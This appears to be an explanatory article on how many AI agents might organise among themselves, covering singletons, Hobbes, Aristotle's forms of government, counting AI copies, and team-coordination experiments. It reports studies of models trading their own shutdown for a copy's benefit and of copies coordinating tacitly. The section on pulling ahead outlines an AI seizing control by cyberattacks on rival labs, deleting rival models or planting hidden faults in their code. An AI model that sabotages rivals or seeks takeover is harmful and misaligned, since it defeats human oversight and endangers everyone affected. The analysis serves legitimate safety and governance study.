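# How multiple AI systems might organise among themselves: central authority, democracy or distributed control

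## What it would mean for AI systems to govern themselves

Self-government among AI systems is a topic in AI safety and political theory. It concerns what happens when many capable AI systems with different tasks and owners interfere with each other. Writers have proposed that such systems might settle their conflicts through a single central authority, a balance of power among a few rivals, voting, many small groups that members can leave, or constitutions that divide power. Most of this literature is theoretical and draws on the history of human government. In newer, experimental work, researchers place groups of AI systems in markets, games and simulated societies and record what they do.

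An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions over time, for a user, an owner or itself. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose three agents rent computing capacity from the same data centre. One buys stock for a supermarket chain, one schedules operating theatres for a hospital, and one balances supply and demand on a regional power grid. On an icy evening all three need more capacity than usual. The grid controller has to rerun its forecasts, the scheduler has to rebuild the night's list after a motorway accident, and the purchasing agent is trying to buy before prices move. The data centre has 100 units to spare, each agent asks for 50, and no human is deciding how to divide them. AI agents are likely to compete for computing capacity. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article, that almost any goal takes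 resources and that an AI cannot run without computing power.

Any solution involves three jobs. The first is deciding how many units each agent gets, or the rule for dividing them. The second is enforcing that decision. If the purchasing agent takes 50 units regardless, something must cut it off or penalise it. The third is settling disputes about how the decision applies. If the agents have agreed that emergencies come first, but the grid controller classes its forecast as an emergency and the scheduler classes it as routine, some body has to rule on which it is. Aristotle made a similar division when he found in every constitution a part that deliberates, a part made up of offices, and a part that judges.

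One body can make the rules, enforce them and hear complaints, or several can share these jobs. Three agents might vote on how to share a data centre, its access software might enforce the result, and a fourth AI might hear complaints. Who does each job matters because an agent that can cut the others off from the data centre has little reason to respect a vote it has lost.

An order is a lasting arrangement that fixes who decides, who enforces and who settles disputes among agents. A bargain that divides 100 units for one evening is not an order, because it doesn't settle how later decisions will be made. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as an order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In a multipolar order, several agents hold comparable power and none rules the rest. A constitution among AI agents is the set of rules that fixes who may make,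 apply and change the other rules.

AI systems govern themselves to the extent that they, rather than people, do these jobs. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company each received an agent, built on one of its Claude models and given $100 to spend, that bought and sold belongings on the employee's behalf. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention. The agents decided what to trade and at what price, but people did nearly everything else. Anthropic set up the market and the channel that gave each agent its turn, and the employees brought in the goods and handed them over. No agent had to deal with a seller who refused to hand over an item.

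### When many instances count as one agent

The data-centre case has three agents only by stipulation. The purchasing agent might be forty instances (running copies) of one model, one for each supplier, and the hospital might use the same model under another name. The number of agents matters once they vote, sign agreements or face penalties. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined household in 2030. A Claude agent, asked to speed up the internet connection, creates seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT service and many small Qwen models, and coordinates with the family's Alexa. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. It is unclear whether the Claude agents are one actor or eighteen, and whether the Qwen models count at all.

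*The Pando Problem* raises the same difficulty with Pando, an aspen grove in Utah whose thousands of trunks grow from one root system and share one genome. Whether it is one organism or many depends on the reason for asking, and the question gets harder to answer if someone plants a cutting elsewhere or grafts a foreign branch onto a trunk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares count a system as a single AI, however large it becomes, so long as its parts do not seriously compete with one another. Under this rule, instances that work toward the same end are parts of one AI. The rule appears in a footnote to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They adopt it partly to simplify their explanation, and they suspect that the question of whether such a system is one AI or many is more semantic than substantive.

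The question looks less semantic when a thousand copies of one model serve a thousand different owners. If each copy adopts its owner's goal, the copies will bid against each other, and by the rule they are a thousand agents, however similar their weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves). If the copies share an underlying goal beyond their instructions, by the same rule they are one AI, though each of the thousand owners believes they have their own representative. These two situations could look the same from outside for a long time.

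Training might lead copies of a model to share the same goals or to have different ones. Arbel and colleagues borrow from philosophy the idea of an indexical goal, one that its holder counts as met only if the holder personally meets it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. A model trained to be helpful may likewise have the goal that *it* helps *its* user. Copying that model a thousand times copies the wording of the goal, but "its user" then refers to a different person for each copy, so the copies have different goals.

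Project Deal came close to running this test, since all 69 agents in the real market were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In one sale, a copy asked for about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bicycle, another offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Here the copies seem to have acted as separate agents, each serving its own owner. But owners who told their agents to bargain hard got no statistically significant advantage from it, once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices those owners had asked for. The copies seem to have bargained in much the same way for different owners. The stakes were also small and the owners were colleagues, so the market is weak evidence about how copies would behave if their owners were enemies.

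AI systems can coordinate just because they do business in the same way. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups in games where players try to match one another's choices without communicating. A thousand copies of a model with rival owners might then raise their prices at the same time, or all turn away the same customer, without sharing a goal or exchanging messages.

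Experiments can partly test whether a model cares about its copies. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed models in a fictitious environment where an instance earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits a round for upkeep, and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses between packages that give different amounts to itself and to another instance, whose description varies. OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 valued the other instance's credits as highly as its own when that instance was described as its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. Perrault and Wilder then offered a package that would shut the model down and give the other instance 10,000 extra credits. Sol often accepted when the other instance was called a "continuation" but almost never when it was called a "fork", although the descriptions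 were otherwise identical.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every counterparty's credits as much as its own. The main exception was a model said to spend its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Fable began to favour its own copies only when the prompt explained that the score would be an average over many repeated runs. How older models treated themselves also depended on the prompt in an earlier experiment, *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), where models played a game in which each player could contribute points to a shared pot. Telling a model that its opponent was itself, instead of "another AI agent", made it contribute more under some prompts and less under others.

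Perrault and Wilder warn that a new framing can change such behaviour dramatically, and their environment is obviously artificial. But if one word can move the boundary between self and other, these models probably have no settled boundary for a definition to pick out. Perrault and Wilder supply a way to look for one, which is to see whether an agent still helps its copies when their rewards are opposed to its own. It should continue if it helps because it cares about the group, and stop if it helps because the copies share its goals.

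*Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends a different unit, the persona, which is a profile of character traits that persists across conversations when a model brings it up again. Its example is Chanda, whose captors run several instances of him at once to get more code out of him. The instances are unaware of each other but share his skills, temperament and values, so it seems natural to call all of them Chanda. The paper acknowledges the main objection, that nothing psychological connects the instances and they can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. The persona view may be right as an account of minds, but it does little to settle questions of government, because two Chandas who both need the last 50 units of capacity are still in dispute.

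That leaves goals as the basis for counting, and Arbel and colleagues show why with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never restrain Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But suppose each twin is content as long as *either* of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and sign her property over to Betty before the court can seize it, so the law has to treat the pair as one.

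It seems necessary to count agents by the goals at stake in each dispute. The thousand copies may count as a thousand agents when the dispute is over the price of a bicycle, but as a single agent when it is over retiring the model they all run on. Goals are hard to observe, though. Arbel and colleagues note that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### Aristotle's table applied to AI

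Aristotle sorted governments by whether one person, a few or many rule, and by whether they rule for the common benefit or their own. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), applies the resulting six categories to three scenarios for very advanced AI. In the singleton scenario, one AI, or the organisation that controls it, monopolises overwhelming intelligence. In the multipolar scenario, a few states or companies hold such systems and compete. In the ecosystem scenario, many AIs, people and firms depend on one another in a network that formed spontaneously. This last scenario comes from Japanese alignment researchers, beginning with a 2017 interview with Hiroshi Yamakawa. Inoue thinks nearly all conceivable situations converge on one of the three.

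| Who rules | For the common benefit | For the rulers' own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One (singleton) | Philosopher king or monarchy: alignment succeeds, meaning that the AI's goals fit what people intended, and it weighs the welfare of humanity as a whole | Tyranny: alignment fails and the AI puts its own objective first, with a risk of human extinction |
| Few (multipolar) | Aristocracy: the rivals build something like a much stronger nuclear non-proliferation treaty; possible but "highly improbable" | Oligarchy: each rival pursues its own interest and the collective result is ruinous |
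| Many (ecosystem) | Polity or timocracy: coordination works and the members' interests complement each other | Mob rule: short-term opportunism, exhausted common resources, or errors that spread through the network |

Inoue judges the ecosystem the most desirable and promising of the three. The table is a useful overview, and it leads readers to consider whose interests an order serves, a question often skipped in discussions of AI power. But it has several problems as a source of predictions.

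The first row is the wrong place for the singleton. Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a universal, self-enforcing moral code. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and may contain many independent agents with their own goals. Whether something is a singleton depends on whether anything stands above the highest decision-maker, while Aristotle's rows classify governments by how many take part in the decision. If the purchasing agent, the scheduler and the grid controller set up one binding authority over all computing capacity and ran it by majority vote, they would create a small-scale singleton with many rulers, which Inoue's table has no category for.

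Even with better labels, the rows would require a count of rulers, and it is unclear how to count AI systems. A thousand copies with a single goal belong in the top row or the bottom row depending on whether they count as one ruler or many. Aristotle also had doubts about classifying governments by the number of rulers. He thought that wealth separates oligarchy from democracy, and that the number of rulers differs only because the rich are usually few and the poor many.

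Inoue's account of the singleton also contradicts itself. In defining the term, Inoue says that even a successfully aligned singleton would have instrumental reasons to perfect technologies for shaping the world to its own design, and infers that it would not in principle take the welfare of others into account. Inoue then allows that an aligned singleton could take others' welfare into account, and calls it a philosopher king. The second position is sounder, because an AI that wants the means to reshape the world could still include other people's welfare in its design. But then the AI's goals determine which column of the table it belongs in, and Inoue has to bring those goals in from outside. The table therefore names the result of successful alignment without giving any reason to expect it.

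The claim about the bottom row matters most because Inoue's preference for the ecosystem depends on it. Inoue writes that mutual dependence "inevitably incorporates perspectives oriented toward the common good", arguing that a collapse of the network would threaten every member's goals, so advanced AIs would have strong reasons to keep it stable. This gives some reason to expect that AIs would not wreck the network, but much less to expect that they would not take more than their share of what it produces. Inoue also lists the exhaustion of common resources among the ways into mob rule, which could hardly happen if concern for the common good were inevitable.

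In the game that Long and Teplica used, two players depend on each other but have no immediate incentive to contribute. Each receives 10 points and puts *C* of them into a pot. The experimenters multiply the total *T* by 1.6 and split it evenly, so a player ends the round with (10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2. If both put in everything, each ends with 16. If neither contributes, each ends with 10. But each point a player puts in returns only 0.8 to that player, so one who cares only about points contributes nothing, whatever the other does. A player who puts in all 10 when the other puts in nothing ends with 8, while the other ends with 18. Repeated rounds, reputation or penalties can make contributing worthwhile, but then they produce the cooperation that Inoue attributes to dependence.

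Dependence may also be unequal. Aristotle excluded artisans from citizenship in his best state while conceding that the city could not exist without them. He saw nothing absurd in this, because he held that people could be necessary to a community without belonging to it. A strong argument for the ecosystem would have to show that the harm a member does comes back to it soon enough and heavily enough to outweigh the gain, and that the member cannot simply replace whoever it has harmed. The last condition looks hard to meet among AIs, because if the grid controller harms the hospital's scheduler, someone can start another scheduler.

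The name of Inoue's best outcome, "timocracy", is a smaller oddity. In *Of the three forms of constitution*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses the word for government based on an assessment of property, and ranks it the worst of the three proper forms. Taken literally among AI agents, it would mean that only those with enough computing power have a say.

### What an argument from human history has to show

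Inoue reports "remarkable similarities" between the behaviour expected in the three scenarios and historical forms of government. These arise because Inoue sorted the scenarios into Aristotle's forms of government, and any three scenarios sorted this way would have resembled historical governments. As well as pointing to a resemblance, anyone arguing from human history has to identify what caused the outcome among people, show that the same cause would be at work among AI agents, and show that nothing peculiar to AIs would cancel it. They should also account for the cases that had the opposite outcome.

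Bostrom observes that human organisation has grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances, and that extending this trend leads to a singleton, a single power at the top level. The trend alone doesn't explain why this would happen, and it includes no earlier case of several top-level powers becoming one. Bostrom seems aware of this weakness. He calls the singleton hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it more likely true than not. He also suggests a possible cause, worsening coordination problems that only a singleton could solve, and says that cryptography might work against one.

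Aristotle's claim about the middle class is more useful because it gives a cause. He held that a constitution lasts where the middle class outnumbers the rich, the poor or both, because the rich and the poor distrust each other too much to take turns in office, but each will accept someone in between as arbiter. We can check whether the same cause is present among AI systems by asking whether there are enough agents of middling power and whether the strong and the weak both trust them, though the answer may well be no.

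The hardest condition to check is that nothing specific to AIs gets in the way. AI agents can copy themselves and think far faster than people, and they may be able to merge and to inspect one another's minds for honesty.

Locke argued in *Second Treatise on Government*, published in 1690, that people in a state of nature are equals, none with authority over another, because they are "creatures of the same species and rank" with the same faculties. Copies of one model fit that premise better than humans do, but agents built on different models do not fit it, and in Project Deal the difference affected prices. In two of the market's four runs, Anthropic gave some employees an agent based on Opus 4.5 and others one based on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Across the four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was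 $12. The employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them.

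## Rule by one central authority

AI agents that cannot agree on how to share a data centre could give one body the power to decide for all of them and to enforce its decisions. Thomas Hobbes made the best-known argument for such an arrangement among people in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined life without any government and used it to argue for an all-powerful ruler. He had lived through the English Civil War and thought almost any government was better than another civil war.

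He begins by arguing that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others who feel threatened. Since people have similar chances of success, they have similar hopes of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies.

Distrust makes this worse. A farmer who has planted a good field can expect others to come and take it. The safest response is to subdue them first, and to continue until nobody left is strong enough to be dangerous. Some people also conquer because they enjoy it, so even neighbours who would be content with what they have must expand, since they could not hold out for long by defence alone. The result is a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes calls it war even when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather is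 a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

Everyone can see that peace would be better, so they might promise to leave each other alone. But in many bargains one side has to act first. In *Part I* of the book, Hobbes distinguishes a cash sale, where both sides hand over at once, from a deal in which one side delivers now and trusts the other to deliver later. Suppose the hospital's scheduler gives up its 50 units of capacity tonight because the grid controller promises it extra units tomorrow. By tomorrow the controller has already benefited, and its promise is its only reason to deliver the extra units. This is a commitment problem, in which the parties cannot bind themselves to a deal that one of them will later want to break. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", Hobbes writes in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. His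 remedy is for everyone to hand their power to one person or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. This sovereign can then punish anyone who breaks a promise.

Hobbes thought the sovereign's power had to be undivided and unlimited, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains why. If one body makes the laws and another enforces them, a disagreement between the two can paralyse the government or start a civil war. If the sovereign's power has limits, someone has to judge whether the sovereign has overstepped them. That judge either has limited power too, and so needs another judge, or has unlimited power and is the real sovereign.

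### Which premises hold among AIs

Resources are scarce in the data centre, where three agents want 150 units and only 100 are available. Building more capacity might not end the shortage, because agents can copy themselves to use it.

Rough equality among AI systems is much less certain. An AI that runs on thousands of machines in several countries has no single body to attack. Weaker agents might still find a flaw in its software or join forces against it, so some of the equality Hobbes described could remain. But an AI so strong that no plot or alliance threatened it would have no reason to give up any power in return for others giving up theirs. A later chapter of *Leviathan* allows that anyone with irresistible power could have ruled by that power, without consent.

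Great inequality therefore still leads to a central ruler, but the ruler takes power instead of receiving it. *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth* describes both routes. People may agree to set up a sovereign, or a conqueror may spare the defeated in exchange for obedience. Hobbes considered the two equally legitimate, since people submit out of fear in either case. But the routes differ for the weaker party, because agents of similar strength can refuse bad terms, while a defeated agent takes what it is offered. Human conquerors have usually needed living subjects to work the land and pay taxes, but an AI that can fill any job with a copy of itself may not need the agents it defeats.

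Whether mutual fear would carry over to AIs depends on what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars disagree about the cause even for people. On one reading, war comes from short-sightedness. On another, it comes from passions such as pride and envy, perhaps in only a few people. On a third, everyone is perfectly rational but caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would do better at peace. If either of the first two readings is right, AIs without short-sightedness or such passions might avoid war. If the third is right, greater intelligence doesn't help unless the AIs can also verify each other's intentions or bind themselves, perhaps by agreeing by treaty to create a central enforcer.

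The sovereign's threats might also work differently on AI systems. Hobbes lists the fear of death among the passions that incline people to peace. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, one model often accepted its own shutdown in return for credits given to an instance described as its "continuation". Threatening to shut down such an agent would do little to deter it, so a sovereign would have to threaten its goals.

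Hobbes also says that kings remain in the state of nature, with no power above them. They face each other like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies on their borders. He says this does not cause the misery that individuals would suffer without government, because the kings keep their subjects in work. An AI that runs a large company or directs thousands of instances may resemble a king more than a lone individual, and *Leviathan* provides a weaker case for putting such agents under a common ruler.

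### Bostrom's singleton

A singleton extends the idea of a sovereign to the whole world. As Bostrom describes it, a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A singleton may not look like a government. If every advanced society came to hold the same values, Bostrom would count those values and the people who hold them as one agency. A machine singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life, guaranteeing security and leaving other matters to the people living under it. In the data centre, the singleton might be a cap on each agent's share that no agent can remove. Agents could freely trade units below the cap.

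Any singleton can solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. One example is an arms race, which is expensive even if no war follows and which no side can safely quit alone. Bostrom also worries about a race to colonise space, which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts would waste resources that everyone could have used. If one state or group gained a decisive lead in technology, it might harm everyone else or take most of the resources. A singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more equally.

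His last example is evolution. Suppose one kind of AI spends all its income on making copies and grows by 10 per cent a round, while another spends a tenth of its income on helping people and grows by 9 per cent. If they start out equally numerous, the first kind is about two and a half times as numerous after 100 rounds, and its share keeps rising, though nobody chose this outcome. A singleton could tax copying or reward the helpful kind until both kinds grew at the same rate.

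The main objection to a singleton is that everyone would depend on one system, so its failure would affect everyone. Today, if a state adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors can overtake it or invade, and some of its people can leave. Inventions made elsewhere reach it eventually, and its citizens can look at more successful countries and demand reform. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good one might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger. That seems a limited safeguard, because a singleton that had gone bad could reduce or end that variety. He also lists as disadvantages the extra bureaucracy and the risk of war if someone tries to create a singleton by force while others still have significant power.

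Hobbes's argument that an oppressive government is better than civil war is weaker when applied to a singleton, a single authority with control over the whole world. Oppressive governments have so far been temporary, but Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable.

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom cites the historical trend towards larger political units and describes two ways it might happen. One power might gain a decisive lead in technology and stop the others from catching up. Or support for a singleton might build gradually, with a catastrophe speeding up the process, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Those two bodies are poor evidence for the hypothesis, though, because even after the world wars the great powers did not give either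 one authority over themselves. A singleton seems more likely to form through a sudden lead in AI.

### How one AI could pull ahead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could overcome all rivals combined. Hobbes noticed that when the numbers on each side are small, a small addition to one side can be enough to win, and that this encourages attack. Only a few organisations may be building the most capable AIs, so the size of a lead matters a great deal.

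Suppose two AIs improve at the same rate, each doubling its capability in a time *D*, and one started earlier by a lead time *L*. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. With a lead of one month and a doubling time of six months, that is 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, so the leader is about 12 per cent more capable. If capability doubles every week, a month contains about 4.35 doublings and the leader is about 20 times as capable, which is very likely a winning position. The ratio stays constant in both cases, so the leader doesn't increase its relative advantage just by waiting.

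This result depends on the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much faster an AI improves once it has become more capable. Suppose the speed of improvement is proportional to capability raised to the power *p*. If *p* is 1, capability grows exponentially and the ratio between leader and follower is constant, as above. If *p* is ½, each gain speeds up further work by less, and capability grows roughly with the square of time. A leader six months into its run is then (6/5)², or 1.44, times as capable as a rival one month behind. After 24 months it is only (24/23)², or 1.09, times as capable, so the follower is catching up in relative terms.

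If *p* is 2, each improvement speeds up later ones so much that capability in the model becomes infinite after a finite time. Suppose the leader would reach that point in month 12. The leader is 1.09 times as capable as its rival after one month, twice as capable after eleven, and three times as capable half a month later. No real system could reach infinite capability, but a small lead could become enormous before physical limits stopped the growth.

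The evidence on which case applies is indirect. Each equal reduction in a language model's prediction error has required multiplying the resources used, which suggests diminishing returns. Algorithms have also improved at a fairly steady rate, even though the number of people working on them and the money spent grew quickly. However, a system that learned new skills as it worked might not follow these trends.

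More resources can also bring more than proportional gains, as Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* explains. A company with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of its model, which doubles its output. It can also train a better model, which gets more work out of each unit of computing power. If the better model is 10 per cent more productive, total output rises to 2.2 times the original level. Epoch AI adds that prices may fall as output rises, which would reduce the gain. This advantage comes from being large and does not by itself show that an AI can keep making itself smarter.

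Doubling every week also requires very short improvement cycles. If training a successor takes three to six months, a laboratory with a one-month lead will not finish a generation before its rival starts training the same one. An AI could improve the software around a model much faster than it could train a new model, but it would still have to wait for chips and power stations.

A leader must then use its advantage to take control before its rivals catch up. The quickest way is probably a cyberattack on the organisations training those rivals. The leader could delete a rival's models, or insert small, hard-to-trace faults into its code that make each new model slightly worse. Winning elections, or earning enough to buy up the world's computing power, would probably take too long if the lead is only a few months. But in a close race the defenders would have AIs nearly as good as the attacker's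 and wouldn't need to work in secret. Success would therefore depend as much on whether attack is easier than defence as on the size of the lead.

Most of the fighters who took the Aztec capital in the Spanish conquest were the empire's Indigenous enemies. The conquest is often cited as an example of a decisive advantage, in which a few hundred men with better weapons brought down a large state. The Indigenous fighters' role makes the Spaniards' own advantage look smaller, and suggests that a leader may need allies to win.

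Strong security protects a laboratory from a hostile AI, but it also stops a well-intentioned AI from shutting down a dangerous project at a rival laboratory. It therefore makes either kind of AI less likely to become a singleton, the one central authority.

An AI might gain central authority without one decisive moment if its size lets it keep growing faster than everyone else. Weaker rivals could respond by forming a coalition. Large human organisations have also faced a difficulty that they created themselves.

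### Why large organisations decay, and why AIs might not

Conquest brings land and people, which supply soldiers for further conquest. If size only helped, some early empire should have grown until it ruled the world. Something must get worse as organisations grow, or perhaps as they age.

One reason to use a hierarchy is that it reduces communication. Ten people who all need to talk to each other form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. In a hierarchy, most of these pairs don't need to talk. If everyone has ten subordinates, three layers below the top can hold a thousand people. But each layer distorts the information it passes on and slows decisions.

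Conflicts of interest are probably more damaging. In a company of ten, everyone does badly if the company fails, but a manager in a company of 100,000 has almost no effect on whether it survives, and gets promoted by impressing other managers. In an extreme case, a Roman general who could win back a lost province might also march on Rome, so it could be rational for an emperor to get rid of his best commanders. Cheating is also harder to notice in a large organisation, and some of the people who are supposed to catch the cheats may join them. These problems take time to develop, so an organisation can grow far beyond the size it can sustain and then collapse.

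AIs might avoid much of this. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that most of the cost of coordinating people comes from differences in their values. Dai imagines a company whose workers are all copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Each copy would try to do what the chief executive wants, so the executive would not need to monitor them for selfishness, and they would have no reason to hide information from one another.

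A supplier that makes a part for $20 and charges everyone $100 won't sell to a hospital that would pay only $80, although any price between $20 and $80 would leave both better off. The supplier can't ask what the hospital would pay, because the hospital would give a low figure. If copies of one AGI ran both organisations for the same principal, the hospital could say truthfully how much the part is worth to it and receive it at cost. As far as efficiency goes, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy. Some countries might put all their industry under one AGI for this reason and outcompete those that refused.

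Hobbes considered a similar case, that of bees and ants, which live together without a government. In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth* he says that their common good is the same as their private good, so they achieve the common good by pursuing their own. AI copies that share a goal would be like them in this respect. But he also says that people, unlike bees, need a sovereign because they reason about how to run their common affairs, many think they could do it better, and they can persuade others. AI copies can reason and talk too, so they might agree entirely about what they want and still disagree about how to get it. They would then need a way to decide, though perhaps no punishments.

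The argument also holds only if the copies share a goal, which they would not if each cared about its own user. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that the argument would not apply to an economy of separate AI services, each built for a particular task. Dai agreed, and took this as a reason to expect competition to favour a single AGI over such services.

Shah's broader objection came from working in large companies. His aims did not conflict with the company's, but its plan was too large and complicated for him to understand, and even perfectly loyal workers might face the same difficulty. Dai answered that a company could let its divisions run almost independently, each with its own accounts, and coordinate them centrally only where that helped. Shah then worried that a division that had become a monopoly might perform badly with nothing to replace it. He thought the resulting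 loss was probably small, and by the end of the exchange he was more convinced that conflicts of interest are the larger problem.

Dai and Shah disagreed more about countries. Dai thought that states with less efficient economies would fall behind in resources and bargaining power. Shah replied that such countries don't vanish, and that their voters may prefer something other than maximum output. He argued that unless something eliminates inefficient states, competition needn't make all of them centralise, though he accepted that direct military competition would push them to do so. Dai also recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning about predictions like his own.

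Shared values wouldn't prevent another kind of decay. A successful organisation has profitable work to do, so it gives up more by experimenting than a newcomer does. It can sensibly keep improving what already works until the world changes and a competitor replaces it. AI copies with identical goals could all make this mistake at once. When a company makes it, the competitor at least puts the better method into use. A singleton has no competitor, so it could keep using a worse method indefinitely unless it deliberately ran experiments that looked wasteful.

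### Teams of AI agents with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared centralised teams of AI agents with four other arrangements across six sets of tasks. In the centralised teams, a coordinator divided up the work, and checked and combined the results. In the peer-to-peer teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct contact between workers. In a fourth arrangement, the agents worked separately and their answers were simply joined together. The fifth was a single agent working alone. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

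These tests measure task performance, not political stability, because no agent could gain by disobeying the coordinator or taking its place. Simulated societies in which agents can rob each other and submit to a sovereign come closer to testing Hobbes's argument.

On five of the six sets of tasks, the teams' average success rates were as follows.

| Task | One agent | Central coordinator | Peer-to-peer |
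|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

The type of task mattered far more than whether the team had a coordinator. Financial analysis splits easily into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting in Minecraft, a building game, is a short sequence of steps. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item, while centralised teams assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see. On the sixth set, which involved typing commands into a computer, centralised teams succeeded 28 per cent of the time and single agents 34 per cent.

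Central coordination limited the spread of mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' transcripts that errors grew 4.4-fold in centralised teams, 7.8-fold in peer-to-peer teams and 17.2-fold when agents worked separately. But centralised teams were not more successful overall. They completed 46.3 per cent of tasks, against 47.7 per cent for peer-to-peer teams and 46.6 per cent for single agents. Once the researchers allowed for other features of the teams, the spread of errors did not by itself predict success.

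The coordinator did not have to be the most capable member. On web research, centralised teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than those with a strong coordinator and weak workers, for models from all three companies. So a weak AI may be able to organise stronger ones that want to cooperate. Hobbes's sovereign has to meet a much harder requirement, because it must be able to force the others to cooperate.

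*Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends combining central and decentralised control, in the hope of getting the overall coordination of one and the resilience of the other. Kim and colleagues tested hybrid teams, which did not get this benefit. They completed 45.2 per cent of tasks and used over six times as many reasoning turns as a single agent, while centralised teams used just under four times as many. Their rate of failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments was 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent under a central coordinator.

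The results are relevant to the disagreement between Dai and Shah because the agents in each team had no rival interests and still needed many extra turns to coordinate. Doubling a team's size roughly tripled the number of turns. By extrapolation, a team of ten would need about 157 turns for work that took a single agent about seven. Shah's worry about communication therefore seems justified for AIs of this kind, even when every member is loyal. However, the models are now more than a year old and could only exchange text. AIs that passed their internal states directly to one another might coordinate far more efficiently, and could then form much larger organisations under one authority.

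## A balance of power among a few rival AIs

An AI that is stronger than each of its rivals may still be unable to rule them, because they can join forces against it. If alliances keep any one AI from taking over, the result is a balance of power, a multipolar order with a few strong members. For example, there might be five AIs, each running a large company or a country's armed forces.

In a balance of power among five AIs, each can watch the other four, and one changing sides can determine who wins a war. Among a hundred thousand weak AIs, no single member's choice matters much, and who prospers depends more on market prices and natural selection than on diplomacy. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), describes competing AIs as having different goals and partial power, with none able to destroy or control another. A balance of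 power doesn't require that last condition, since the strongest AI may well be able to destroy any single rival if the others let it.

### The coalition argument

Suppose five AIs have 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 per cent of the world's military power, and the larger force always wins. The leader can beat any one of the others, but the two AIs with 20 per cent each can beat it together, and all four rivals combined have 70 per cent.

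The rivals also have a reason to act early. If the leader defeats an AI with 20 per cent and takes over its machines intact, it has 50 per cent, as much as the three survivors combined. A second conquest gives it at least 65 per cent. An AI that can work this out has a reason to defend a neighbour it dislikes instead of waiting to be attacked itself. Millidge (2025), in *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a talk about worlds with many competing AIs, expects the others to band together against anyone who is taking over. In strategy games, a player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps growing until they win, but human opponents often see this coming and gang up on the leader.

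The calculation changes if attacking is easier than defending. If one unit of attacking power overcomes *a* units of defending power, the leader can defeat all four rivals at once when 30*a* is greater than 70, which means *a* must be above about 2.3. If the two weakest AIs stay neutral, the leader has to beat only 40, so an *a* above about 1.33 is enough. But once *a* passes 2, even an AI with 15 per cent could defeat the leader by striking first. A large advantage for attackers therefore makes the balance unstable and leaves the leader unsafe.

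### Europe and the Warring States

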